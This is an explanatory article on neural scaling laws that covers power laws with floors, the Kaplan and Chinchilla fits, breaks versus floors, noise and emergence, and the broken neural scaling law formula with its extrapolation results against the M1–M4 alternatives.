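# Broken neural scaling laws: why scaling curves bend and what that means for forecasting AI capability

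## Scaling laws and how they are read

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to the compute used to train it, the amount of training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). To find one, researchers train a series of networks of increasing size, plot the results and fit a curve through the points. They often extend the curve to predict the performance of networks that nobody has trained yet. For language models, the points tend to fall near a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers began training larger and larger models because they expected the line to continue.

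Many measured curves do not stay straight. Some steepen, some flatten, and some show performance worsening for a while before it recovers. A break is a region of scale where a curve passes from one straight stretch to another with a different slope. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed the formula for such curves that gives the subject its name. The formula extends a simpler one for unbroken curves.

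### What a scaling study plots

Scaling laws are fitted to results from a model ladder, a set of models that share one training recipe and differ in scale. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained a ladder of transformers, the network design behind current language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

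The horizontal axis shows one of three inputs: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Because the inputs are related this way, anyone who plots performance against one of them has to decide how to set the others. Kaplan and colleagues found clean trends in each input only when the other two were not limiting performance.

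The vertical axis shows a measure of performance, most often the loss, where lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 5%, and at 2 nats it is about 13.5%. The average weights every token equally, so predicting a comma counts as much as predicting the answer to a sum.

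### The power law and its floor

A power law has the form y = b·x^(−c). Multiplying x by ten divides y by 10^c, whether x starts at a thousand or a trillion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, so the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, a graph with both axes logarithmic. The constant b sets the line's height. The slope at a given x is called the local slope, and for a pure power law it is −c everywhere.

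Loss cannot fall to zero in this way, because text is not fully predictable even to a perfect reader. The usual remedy adds a constant:

y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here a is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no increase in x removes. The rest, b·x^(−c), is the reducible loss; b is its size at x = 1, and c measures how fast it shrinks as x grows. Zhao and Ren (2026) state in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the loss follows this formula over an interval if and only if the reducible loss has a constant slope on a log-log plot there. The formula of Caballero and colleagues reduces to this one when the number of breaks is zero.

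If the exponent for compute is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Another factor of ten cuts the remainder by 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. With an exponent of 0.06, it would take only about a hundred thousand times, so an error of 0.01 in the fitted exponent changes the estimated compute about tenfold.

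The floor makes these plots harder to read because only the reducible part of the loss follows a straight line. If the vertical axis shows the whole loss, the local slope is −c·(y − a)/y. This slope approaches zero as the floor makes up more of the total, so the curve bends even though a and c stay the same. Fitting a straight line to the whole loss therefore gives a different exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) demonstrates this on six models from Pythia, a public series of language models of different sizes. Leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting the floor first is difficult because it requires a very accurate value for the floor, and usually the only source for that value is the fit itself.

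### From digit recognition to Chinchilla

The method predates large language models by decades. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used it to decide whether a new network for recognising handwritten digits was worth training for three weeks on their full database of 60,000 digits. They took three measurements on smaller training sets, fitted a power law with a floor, and extrapolated to the full set. The fit predicted less than half the test error of their older network. They then ran the full training, and the measured error was close to the forecast.

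Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this on a far larger scale at Baidu, using about 50 years of GPU time. They split datasets into subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at each size in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. Most earlier theory had put the exponent at 0.5 or 1, but the measured values mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures reduced the error at each dataset size but did not change the exponent.

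Hestness and colleagues also sketched the curve they expected over the full range of dataset sizes. It starts with a plateau where the model can only guess, continues through the power-law region and ends in a second plateau at the floor. They saw the first plateau in image classifiers given fewer than about 25 pictures per class, but had reached the second only on toy problems.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended scaling laws to parameters and compute. They found that loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.050, across eight orders of magnitude. They saw no departure from this trend at the upper end, but noted that it had to level off eventually, because their formula lets loss approach zero and natural language has nonzero entropy.

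The exponents from these two studies look similar but imply very different resource requirements. The last two columns below follow from the exponents by arithmetic, assuming a floor of zero.

| Study | Task and input | Exponent | Tenfold input multiplies error or loss by | Input needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Image classification, data | 0.309 | 0.49 | 9 times |
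| Hestness and colleagues | Speech recognition, data | 0.299 | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Hestness and colleagues | Translation, data | 0.128 | 0.74 | 225 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language modelling, data | 0.095 | 0.80 | 1,500 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language modelling, parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | 9,100 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language modelling, compute | 0.050 | 0.89 | 1,000,000 times |

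The law that most later work starts from treats parameters and data together. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the sizes of the two penalties, and α and β set how fast each shrinks as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes the exact estimates, but the form is still in use.

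Gopher and Chinchilla show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its parameter penalty is 0.05 nats and its data penalty is 0.25, so it was short of data. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss drops from 1.99 to 1.94. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favoured parameters.

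The joint law also shows how much the scaling exponent depends on whether the floor, E, is counted in the loss. If a developer splits every compute budget in the best way, the reducible loss in Hoffmann's formula falls with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), about 0.15. That is three times Kaplan's 0.050, but Kaplan's figure describes the whole loss. For a model of one billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, close to the best split by Hoffmann's fit, the local slope of the whole loss is −0.05, in line with Kaplan. At Gopher's budget, some 3,500 times larger, it is about −0.02. The close agreement at the smaller budget is probably partly luck, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently. Kaplan's exponent implies that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, but this holds only for a law without a floor. By Hoffmann's fit, halving the reducible loss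 takes about 90 times the compute, and halving the whole loss of that one-billion-parameter model is impossible, because the result would lie below E.

### Upstream and downstream performance

All of this concerns upstream performance, meaning performance on the training objective. Users care about downstream performance, such as whether the model can answer an exam question or write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues already warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

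*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities, even when they differ in size, amount of data or architecture, as long as the mix of training text stays the same. It also finds that the curve from loss to capability varies greatly between tasks and is not always monotonic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that forecasts from loss go wrong because averaging over all tokens discards information about which tokens improved, and because no simple family of curves fits every task. Forecasting what a model will be able to do therefore takes more than a reliable law for loss.

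### Why developers extrapolate, and what the line is worth

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to choose its size and other settings beforehand, using cheaper runs. Picking the method that works best at small scale is risky because another method often overtakes it at larger scale. Fitting a scaling curve to each method can show where this happens. Caballero and colleagues add that forecasting matters for safety, because developers who can predict new capabilities have some chance to prepare for them.

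The trend line also helps researchers find training mistakes, since a bend in a scaling curve can come from a fault in the run. When the loss of their language models drifted above the trend on larger datasets, Hestness and colleagues suspected their training settings. Increasing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap.

There is decent evidence that these regularities are not accidents of one experiment. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the shape of their networks considerably at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few percent. They also got nearly the same exponent when they tested their models on other kinds of text. But the regularities have no accepted explanation. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that without a theory it was hard to tell when their laws could be trusted, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason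 for the power law unclear. Zhao and Ren derive exponents from assumptions about how smooth the target is or how rare its features are, but their models of learning are simplified, and real training need not satisfy those assumptions.

A fitted scaling law should be read as a summary of one training recipe over the range measured. Some of its constants don't describe the network. Kaplan's b, for example, changes with the way text is split into tokens, even when what the model has learned stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different regimes can have different slopes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fits that are too constrained. Even when the form is right, uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of the forecast with every factor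 of ten beyond the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own results. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last third of the points. The three lines differed, so projections from the smallest models did not match those from larger ones. The researchers did not account for this curvature in their analysis, but noted that it might mean even smaller models are best at large compute budgets.

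## What counts as a break in a scaling curve

Straight lines fitted to different parts of a scaling curve often have different slopes, as the three lines of Hoffmann and colleagues did. This does not prove that the curve has a break, because a floor, random variation or the choice of axes can also produce different slopes. Anyone who mistakes one of these for a break will probably forecast poorly.

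### A change of exponent

At a break, the exponent of the reducible loss changes. On a log-log plot, the stretches on either side of the break are properly straight only if the irreducible loss has been subtracted. A full description of a break gives its position (the scale at the middle of the bend), its size (the difference between the two exponents) and its sharpness (how narrow a range of scales the slope changes over).

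The curve y = 1/(1 + x/1000) has a floor of zero and one break. As x rises from well below 1,000 to well above it, y changes from nearly constant at 1 to approximately 1000/x, and the local slope changes from about 0 to about −1. The slope is −0.09 at x = 100, −0.5 at x = 1,000 and −0.91 at x = 10,000, so most of the change is spread over a hundredfold increase in x. A sharper break would complete the same change between, say, x = 900 and x = 1,100.

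By definition, a break has a straight stretch on each side. If the slope drifts across the whole range, the curve has no two power laws to pass between. One could still describe the drift as a very wide break or a string of small ones, but Caballero and colleagues concede that enough smoothly joined straight segments can fit any smooth curve. Calling a curve "broken" is therefore informative only when a few breaks are enough to describe it.

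### Floors that look like breaks

A floor bends the curve when the whole loss is plotted on log-log axes, and that bend can look like a break. For example, y = 1 + 100·x^(−0.5) has a floor of 1 and a constant exponent of 0.5. Its value is 11 at x = 100, 2 at x = 10,000 and 1.1 at x = 1,000,000. The average log-log slope is −0.37 between the first two points and −0.13 between the last two, which looks like a break near x = 10,000. Subtracting the floor leaves 10, 1 and 0.1, and the slope is then −0.5 throughout.

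The subtraction works only if the floor is right. The table shows how the same three points change when an analyst subtracts other values.

| Floor subtracted | Slope, 100 to 10,000 | Slope, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | What the curve seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.37 | −0.13 | Flatten |
| 0.9 | −0.48 | −0.37 | Flatten |
| 1 (correct) | −0.50 | −0.50 | Stay straight |
| 1.05 | −0.51 | −0.64 | Steepen |

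An estimate 5% too high is enough to create a false steepening, which then distorts forecasts. An analyst who believes in the break and extends the second slope to x = 100,000,000 predicts a value of 0.6. The true value is 1.01, and it never falls below 1 at any scale.

A floor can only flatten the curve of total loss, so steepening is better evidence of a break than flattening is, provided nobody has subtracted too large a floor from the loss. Caballero and colleagues treat the initial plateau, where the model can only guess, as a first segment with an exponent of zero, so they count the end of that plateau as a break. They don't count a curve settling onto its floor. This also rules out a ceiling on accuracy, which is the same thing as a floor on the error rate.

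### A gradual decline in very small networks

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, measured a curve that is hard to classify. They trained image classifiers, some small enough for microcontrollers, on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes. One family, ScaleCNN, consisted of eight plain convolutional networks that differed only in width and ranged from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. They trained each network from five seeds. A single power law fitted to the error rate had an exponent of 0.156, but the exponent between neighbouring sizes fell from 0.23 for the smallest networks to 0.10 for the largest.

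Alnemari and colleagues describe this as a broken power law that bends smoothly. Their accuracy figures give exponents of 0.23, 0.20, 0.18, 0.14, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 for the seven steps between sizes. The slope changes from the start and is constant for at most a short stretch at the end.

The researchers also fitted the whole error rate, without subtracting a floor, which is the error that would remain however wide the network became. If the floor is 20% of the test pictures, subtracting it gives seven exponents between 0.34 and 0.49, with no steady decline. Nobody has measured this floor, and 20% is just a value that straightens the curve. Some floor is likely, though, because the training set never grew. In the joint law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the data penalty B/D^β stays constant when only the parameters increase, so it acts as part of the floor. Alnemari and colleagues acknowledge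 that eight sizes are too few to tell a power law from other smooth curves. The exponent does decline when no floor is subtracted, but this is weak evidence for a break.

Their other family, based on MobileNetV2, a network designed for mobile phones, came closer to a limit. Increasing its size from 9 million to 20 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.006. The researchers interpret this as a capacity ceiling on this dataset, which would again be a floor on the error rate and not a break.

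### Jumps, inflections, reversals and noise

A true discontinuity is a jump in value at one scale, with no intermediate values however finely one samples. It differs from a break because the level changes, while the slope may be the same on both sides. A series of models with wide gaps in scale cannot show that a jump is a true discontinuity. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted the scores of the Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well as guessing, and the next largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored far better. The larger model had used 43 times as much training compute, and scores could have risen gently or steeply between those two points.

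Caballero and colleagues filled in such a gap on a small task, the addition of four-digit numbers. They trained on datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples, averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each size, and found a continuous curve with a steep bend at about 415 examples. Individual runs may still have jumped, because averaging can hide jumps that happen at slightly different dataset sizes. But most reported discontinuities are, as far as anyone can tell, steep continuous curves.

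An inflection point is where a curve switches from bending downwards to bending upwards, or the reverse. Whether a curve has one depends on the axes. The example y = 1/(1 + x/1000) has no inflection point on ordinary axes. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the same curve is S-shaped with an inflection point at x = 1,000. On a log-log plot, it has no inflection point, but the break is visible. A power law has no inflection point on ordinary axes, with or without a floor, so finding one there rules out an unbroken power law but does not show that a second power law holds beyond it.

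At a reversal, performance starts to worsen with scale after improving, or starts to improve after worsening. Subtracting a constant cannot change a curve's direction, so a reversal larger than the noise means that no single power law fits. In double descent, for example, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Caballero and colleagues needed two breaks to fit such a curve for translation models of increasing width. If larger models do steadily worse on a task, which researchers call inverse scaling, the curve can follow one exponent with the opposite sign and have no break. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes this variety of shapes as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

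Noise creates false breaks because a local slope is a small difference in performance divided by a small difference in scale. If two losses each have a random error of 1% and the models differ twofold in size, the slope between them has a standard error of about 0.02, which is 40% of the 0.05 exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. With a tenfold difference in size, the standard error drops to 0.006. Small tests add more noise. For example, a logical arguments task that Wei and colleagues classed as emergent has only 32 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

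Using more seeds reduces this noise but does not remove every irregularity. In the MobileNetV2 family, the exponent between the smallest sizes fell from 0.44 to 0.08 and then rose to 0.23, and this pattern appeared across all five seeds. Alnemari and colleagues suspect that the width of certain layers changes in whole-number steps, so that some models gain more capacity than their parameter count suggests. If so, the irregularity comes from how they constructed the series of model sizes.

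### Two meanings of "emergent"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. Whether such thresholds are artefacts of the scoring method is a separate dispute. Caballero and colleagues call any curve with at least one break emergent. By their definition, a curve whose exponent drops from 0.30 to 0.25 is emergent, even if the model was never near chance. They note that this includes nearly every plot in their paper, and that the most extreme cases combine a large change of exponent with a sharp bend.

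The two uses classify some tasks differently. Both teams drew on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. The main comparison by Caballero and colleagues includes five BIG-Bench tasks, among them unit conversion and reasoning about dates. All five are emergent by Caballero and colleagues' definition, but Wei and colleagues list all five as improving smoothly. The curves differ, however, because Caballero and colleagues varied the amount of training data and Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

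Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand into 58 that improve smoothly, 67 emergent ones, 45 flat ones on which no model beat chance, and 40 that fit none of these descriptions. Because "near-random" is a matter of judgement, two researchers had to agree on every emergent label. The labels also depend on which models existed. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 stayed near chance until Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. Without PaLM, Wei and colleagues would have had to class these 42 as flat.

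### Structural breaks

Statisticians use an older and more general term, "structural break", for a point past which the function fitted to one part of the data no longer describes the rest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) apply the term to scaling curves and argue that emergence and U-shaped curves destroy the overall structure that extrapolation depends on. In the preprint, they credited the idea to Caballero and colleagues.

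Whether a curve has a structural break depends on the function fitted to it. For example, a pure power law fitted to y = 1 + 100·x^(−0.5) at small x fails at large x, where y levels off towards 1. This is a structural break, but it disappears if the fitted function includes the floor of 1. A break in a scaling law is a structural break relative to a power law with the correct floor. In principle, this break also disappears if the fitted function includes the bend and can describe both sides of it.

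Econometricians have formal tests for breaks. The Chow test, from 1960, checks whether separate regressions on either side of a chosen point fit significantly better than one regression over all the data. It assumes the analyst knows beforehand where the break would be, which is rarely true of a scaling curve. Later tests allow for an unknown position, but with a series of eight models, a break in the middle leaves only four points on each side.

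### How common irregular curves are

Lourie and colleagues also tried to find out how often downstream performance follows a predictable curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, plotting each model's accuracy against its validation loss, which is its loss on text kept out of training. For reference, they also fitted each task with a formula from that study:

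error = ε − k·exp(−γ·L)

Here L is the validation loss, ε is the error rate the formula approaches at very high loss, k sets how far the error falls as the loss improves, and γ sets how fast it falls. The researchers found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%.

They sorted the tasks into six categories by eye, reasoning that a formal criterion would tie the result to one formula and that researchers might disagree about the criterion too. The last column of the table shows how the definition of a break applies to each category.

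| Category | What performance does as the loss improves | Is there a break? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little variation around the trend | None needed, though a gentle one could go unnoticed |
| Inverse | Falls | Not necessarily |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | Yes, if the reversal exceeds the noise |
| Noisy | Rises, but varies greatly around the trend | Cannot tell |
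| Trendless | Stays flat, or is too noisy to show a trend | Cannot tell |
| Breakthrough | Starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Yes, where it leaves the plateau |

Some of the other 61% of curves are merely noisy, and some may be flat because the models were too weak for the task, so 61% is not the share of curves with breaks. The 39% figure is also rough. If the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%.

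Changing the validation text can reverse a comparison between the same models, because it changes their losses on the horizontal axis but not their task accuracies. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text and worse when it was measured on code.

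The experimental setup also affects whether a trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of 200 saved models from Magnusson and colleagues. The two projects shared ten tasks but differed in details such as network design, prompts and the number of answer choices. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, followed a trend only in Gadre's results. Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend to the narrow range of losses among Magnusson's models. They excluded one shared task, SIQA, because the testing software behind Gadre's results had wrong answers marked as correct.

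These results are decent evidence that irregular curves are easy to find in well-known tests, but they offer less evidence about how common such curves are in general. Both sets of models are small by current standards, and Magnusson's largest has a billion parameters. In a series of models that stops at that size, most of the 42 BIG-Bench tasks that stayed near chance until PaLM would probably look trendless. Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects may share unknown biases, and that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments*, from August 2026, still cites the 39% figure, and adds that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

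*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a more favourable picture, reporting smooth aggregate trends between training compute and accuracy on the benchmarks it covers. It cautions, though, that tasks that combine several skills or are scored against a threshold can look step-like. It also finds that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and that fits to smaller models can be brittle. If this holds generally, a survey of small models will find more irregular curves than a survey of large ones.

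## The broken neural scaling law formula and how well it fits

To extrapolate a curve that bends, a forecaster needs an equation for the bend. Caballero and colleagues take the power law with a floor and multiply its reducible part by one extra factor for each break:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · Π(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or training data, and y is the measure of performance. The symbol Π stands for the product of the factors for all n breaks. Caballero and colleagues call the formula a broken neural scaling law, or BNSL.

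### What each constant does

| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| a | The floor, or more generally the limit that y approaches as x grows |
| b | The height of the first segment |
| c0 | The exponent of the first segment |
| d_i | The scale at the middle of break i |
| c_i | The change of exponent at break i |
| f_i | The width of break i: the smaller the value, the sharper the bend |

Without breaks, the formula has only three constants, a, b and c0. Each break adds three more, so a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants.

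The exponent is c0 on the first segment, c0 + c1 on the second and c0 + c1 + c2 on the third. A positive c_i makes a falling curve steeper, and a negative one makes it flatter or makes it rise. For example, if c0 = 0.3 and c1 = −0.5, the exponent after the break is −0.2, so the reducible part of y rises as x^0.2. If the model is only guessing on the first segment, and the curve is therefore flat (c0 = 0), b is the error rate from guessing minus the floor. On a test with four answer options and a floor of 5%, guessing gives an error rate of 75%, so b is 0.70.

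### Why the segments join smoothly

Taking logarithms shows where the straight segments come from. With the floor subtracted, so that a = 0, the formula becomes

log y = log b − c0·log x − Σ c_i·f_i·log(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))

The first two terms form a straight line on a log-log plot, and each break subtracts one more term. When x is far below d_i, (x/d_i)^(1/f_i) is almost zero, so the logarithm is also almost zero and the break has almost no effect. When x is far above d_i, (x/d_i)^(1/f_i) is so large that the 1 added to it is negligible. The f_i then cancels, and the term becomes approximately c_i·log(x/d_i), another straight line. Subtracting it changes the slope by −c_i. Between these extremes, the slope changes gradually, so the curve has no corner.

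Half of the change in slope has happened by x = d_i. The middle 80% of the change happens while x grows by a factor of 81^f_i, which is about 1.6 when f_i is 0.1 and 81 when f_i is 1.

With a single break and a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.4, d1 = 10,000 and f1 = 0.1, the first segment alone gives 1,000,000^(−0.1) = 0.251 at x = 1,000,000. The ratio x/d1 is 100, and raising it to the power 1/f1 = 10 gives 10^20. Raising 1 + 10^20 to the power −c1·f1 = −0.04 gives 0.158. Multiplying 0.251 by 0.158 gives y = 0.040, so extending the first segment would overestimate y by a factor of about six.

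The next table follows this curve over four powers of ten, with a second version in which the break is much wider.

| x | First segment extended | Curve with f1 = 0.1 | Curve with f1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.482 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Both versions end on the same second segment, 0.398·(x/10,000)^(−0.5). They differ in how early they leave the first one.

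### Astrophysics and an earlier one-break formula

Caballero and colleagues took the idea of a smoothly broken power law from astrophysics, where such laws are common. They cite a 2017 *Nature* article on a break in the energy spectrum of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons.

A version with one break had already appeared in machine learning, in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). Hernandez and colleagues studied models that first train on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then on a smaller dataset of another kind (fine-tuning). They worked out how much fine-tuning data the pretraining was worth, and found that this amount followed a power law when fine-tuning data was scarce. Combining that law with one for pretraining data gave them an equation with five constants. With a floor added, the equation is equivalent to BNSL with one break. According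 to Caballero and colleagues, it came up only in passing. Hernandez and colleagues did not fit it to data, and its break concerns only the number of parameters.

### Curves that simpler formulas cannot describe

The main alternatives to BNSL come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which compares three existing formulas with a new one. In the table, all constants are positive or zero, and y0 is the error or loss of random guessing.

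| Name | Formula | Inflection point on linear axes? | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(−c) | No | No |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(−c) | No | No |
| M3 | y = b·(1/x + g)^c | No | No |
| M4 | (y − a)/(y0 − y)^α = b·x^(−c) | Yes | No |
| BNSL | As above, with at least one break | Yes | Yes |

An inflection point requires the second derivative to change sign. For M1 and M2 the second derivative is b·c·(c + 1)·x^(−c−2), which is positive for every x above zero. For M3 it has the same sign as c + 1 + 2gx, which is also always positive. On linear axes, these three curves therefore fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They cannot describe a task on which error stays near the level of guessing, drops steeply and then levels off.

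Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed the M4 formula after simulating a simple classifier whose training labels were wrong 20% of the time. The classifier's error stayed near the level of random guessing, then fell in a transitional stage, and only then followed a power law. The M2 formula recovered that power law only when fitted to points from the last stage alone, whereas M4 also worked when earlier points were included.

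However, no version of M4 can switch between falling and rising. Solving it for x gives exactly one x for each y, and a curve that fell and then rose would pass through the same y at two values of x. M1 to M3 also always move in one direction, so BNSL is the only one of these formulas that can fit double descent.

When α = 1, M4 becomes y = a + (y0 − a)/(1 + x^c/b), which is a BNSL with one break, c0 = 0, c1 = c and f1 = 1/c. The width of the break therefore depends on the final exponent, c. If c is 0.3, f1 is 3.3, and the middle 80% of the bend spans a two-million-fold increase in x. Changing α loosens this link between width and exponent, and BNSL removes it by making f1 a separate constant.

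### Fitting the constants and choosing the number of breaks

Nonlinear least squares can produce a poor fit for a formula like this if it starts from the wrong values. Caballero and colleagues therefore choose the starting values with a grid search, which tries many combinations of constants and keeps the one with the smallest error.

Both steps minimise the squared difference between log(y + 1) and log(ŷ + 1), where ŷ is the predicted value of y. Adding 1 avoids numerical problems when y is near zero. It also means that the fit minimises absolute errors when y is small, although the researchers later score their forecasts by relative error.

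Neither step can determine the number of breaks, because adding a break never makes the best possible fit worse. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest points, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts those points. They suggest the same test for deciding whether to discard the smallest points. If a curve has a sharp break early on and a gentle one later, a forecaster can drop the points around the sharp break and fit a formula with one break to the rest.

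### The extrapolation contest of 2022

Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on the benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released with M4. Its 72 vision tasks use six image networks of three designs, which Google researchers pretrained on up to 300 million pictures. The researchers then gave the networks 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class from one of four other datasets and measured the error rate. Of the 20 language tasks, five test machine translation, five test next-token prediction and ten come from BIG-Bench. In every task, x is the amount of pretraining data.

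The benchmark's designers fit each formula to the points in the lower half of the range of x and test it on the upper half. They score the forecasts by the root mean squared error of the logarithm of y, so a score of 0.05 means forecasts are typically off by about 5%.

BNSL had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 vision tasks (69.44%) and 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%). M4 came next in vision, with the lowest error on 13.89% of tasks. The table splits BNSL's results by dataset, as counted from the published errors.

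| Dataset | Tasks | BNSL most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Birds 200 | 18 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 18 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | 11 |
| Caltech101 | 18 | 8, and one tie |
| Machine translation | 5 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench | 10 | 7 |
| Next-token prediction | 5 | 3 |

Some of BNSL's wins and losses were large. For one big residual network on ImageNet with 10 examples per class, its error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for M4 and 0.127 for M1. On Caltech101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories, BNSL's error for one network with 10 examples per class was about 0.20, while the plain power law's was 0.135. With 25 examples, the errors were 0.19 and 0.08.

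Caballero and colleagues concede that some of the Caltech101 and BIG-Bench forecasts are unsatisfactory. Judging by eye, they think the largest fitted points lay near or before a break, and that there were too few points to tell a real break from noise. That is plausible, but they formed this view after seeing the results. A forecaster who has only the fitted points would not know which forecasts to distrust.

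There are two reasons to be careful with the percentages. A share of wins depends on which other methods are included: M4 was best on more than 70% of the same vision tasks when it was compared only with M1 to M3. Some of the M4 errors used in the comparison also differ from those Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had published. With the published values, BNSL would have lost three more language tasks, one of them by a very small margin, and its share would have been 60%. Caballero and colleagues got their figures from the benchmark's designers, so the differences may be corrections. The published table does appear to contain a mistake, because two translation rows have identical errors for M2, M3 and M4.

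### The overfitting objection

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) explains why BNSL can follow any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. In logarithmic form, BNSL without its floor is a neural network with one hidden layer, one hidden unit per break, and a direct linear connection from input to output. By a well-known theorem, such a network with enough units can approximate any continuous curve over a limited range to any accuracy. A close fit to points already measured is therefore no evidence that the formula is right.

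Even a formula with three constants can fit existing data well and forecast badly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted M2 to a vision transformer's results on up to 500 million images. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit these results almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 best predicted the results between one and two billion images. The team concluded that researchers should judge scaling laws by extrapolation error, and Caballero and colleagues use that measure to argue for their formula.

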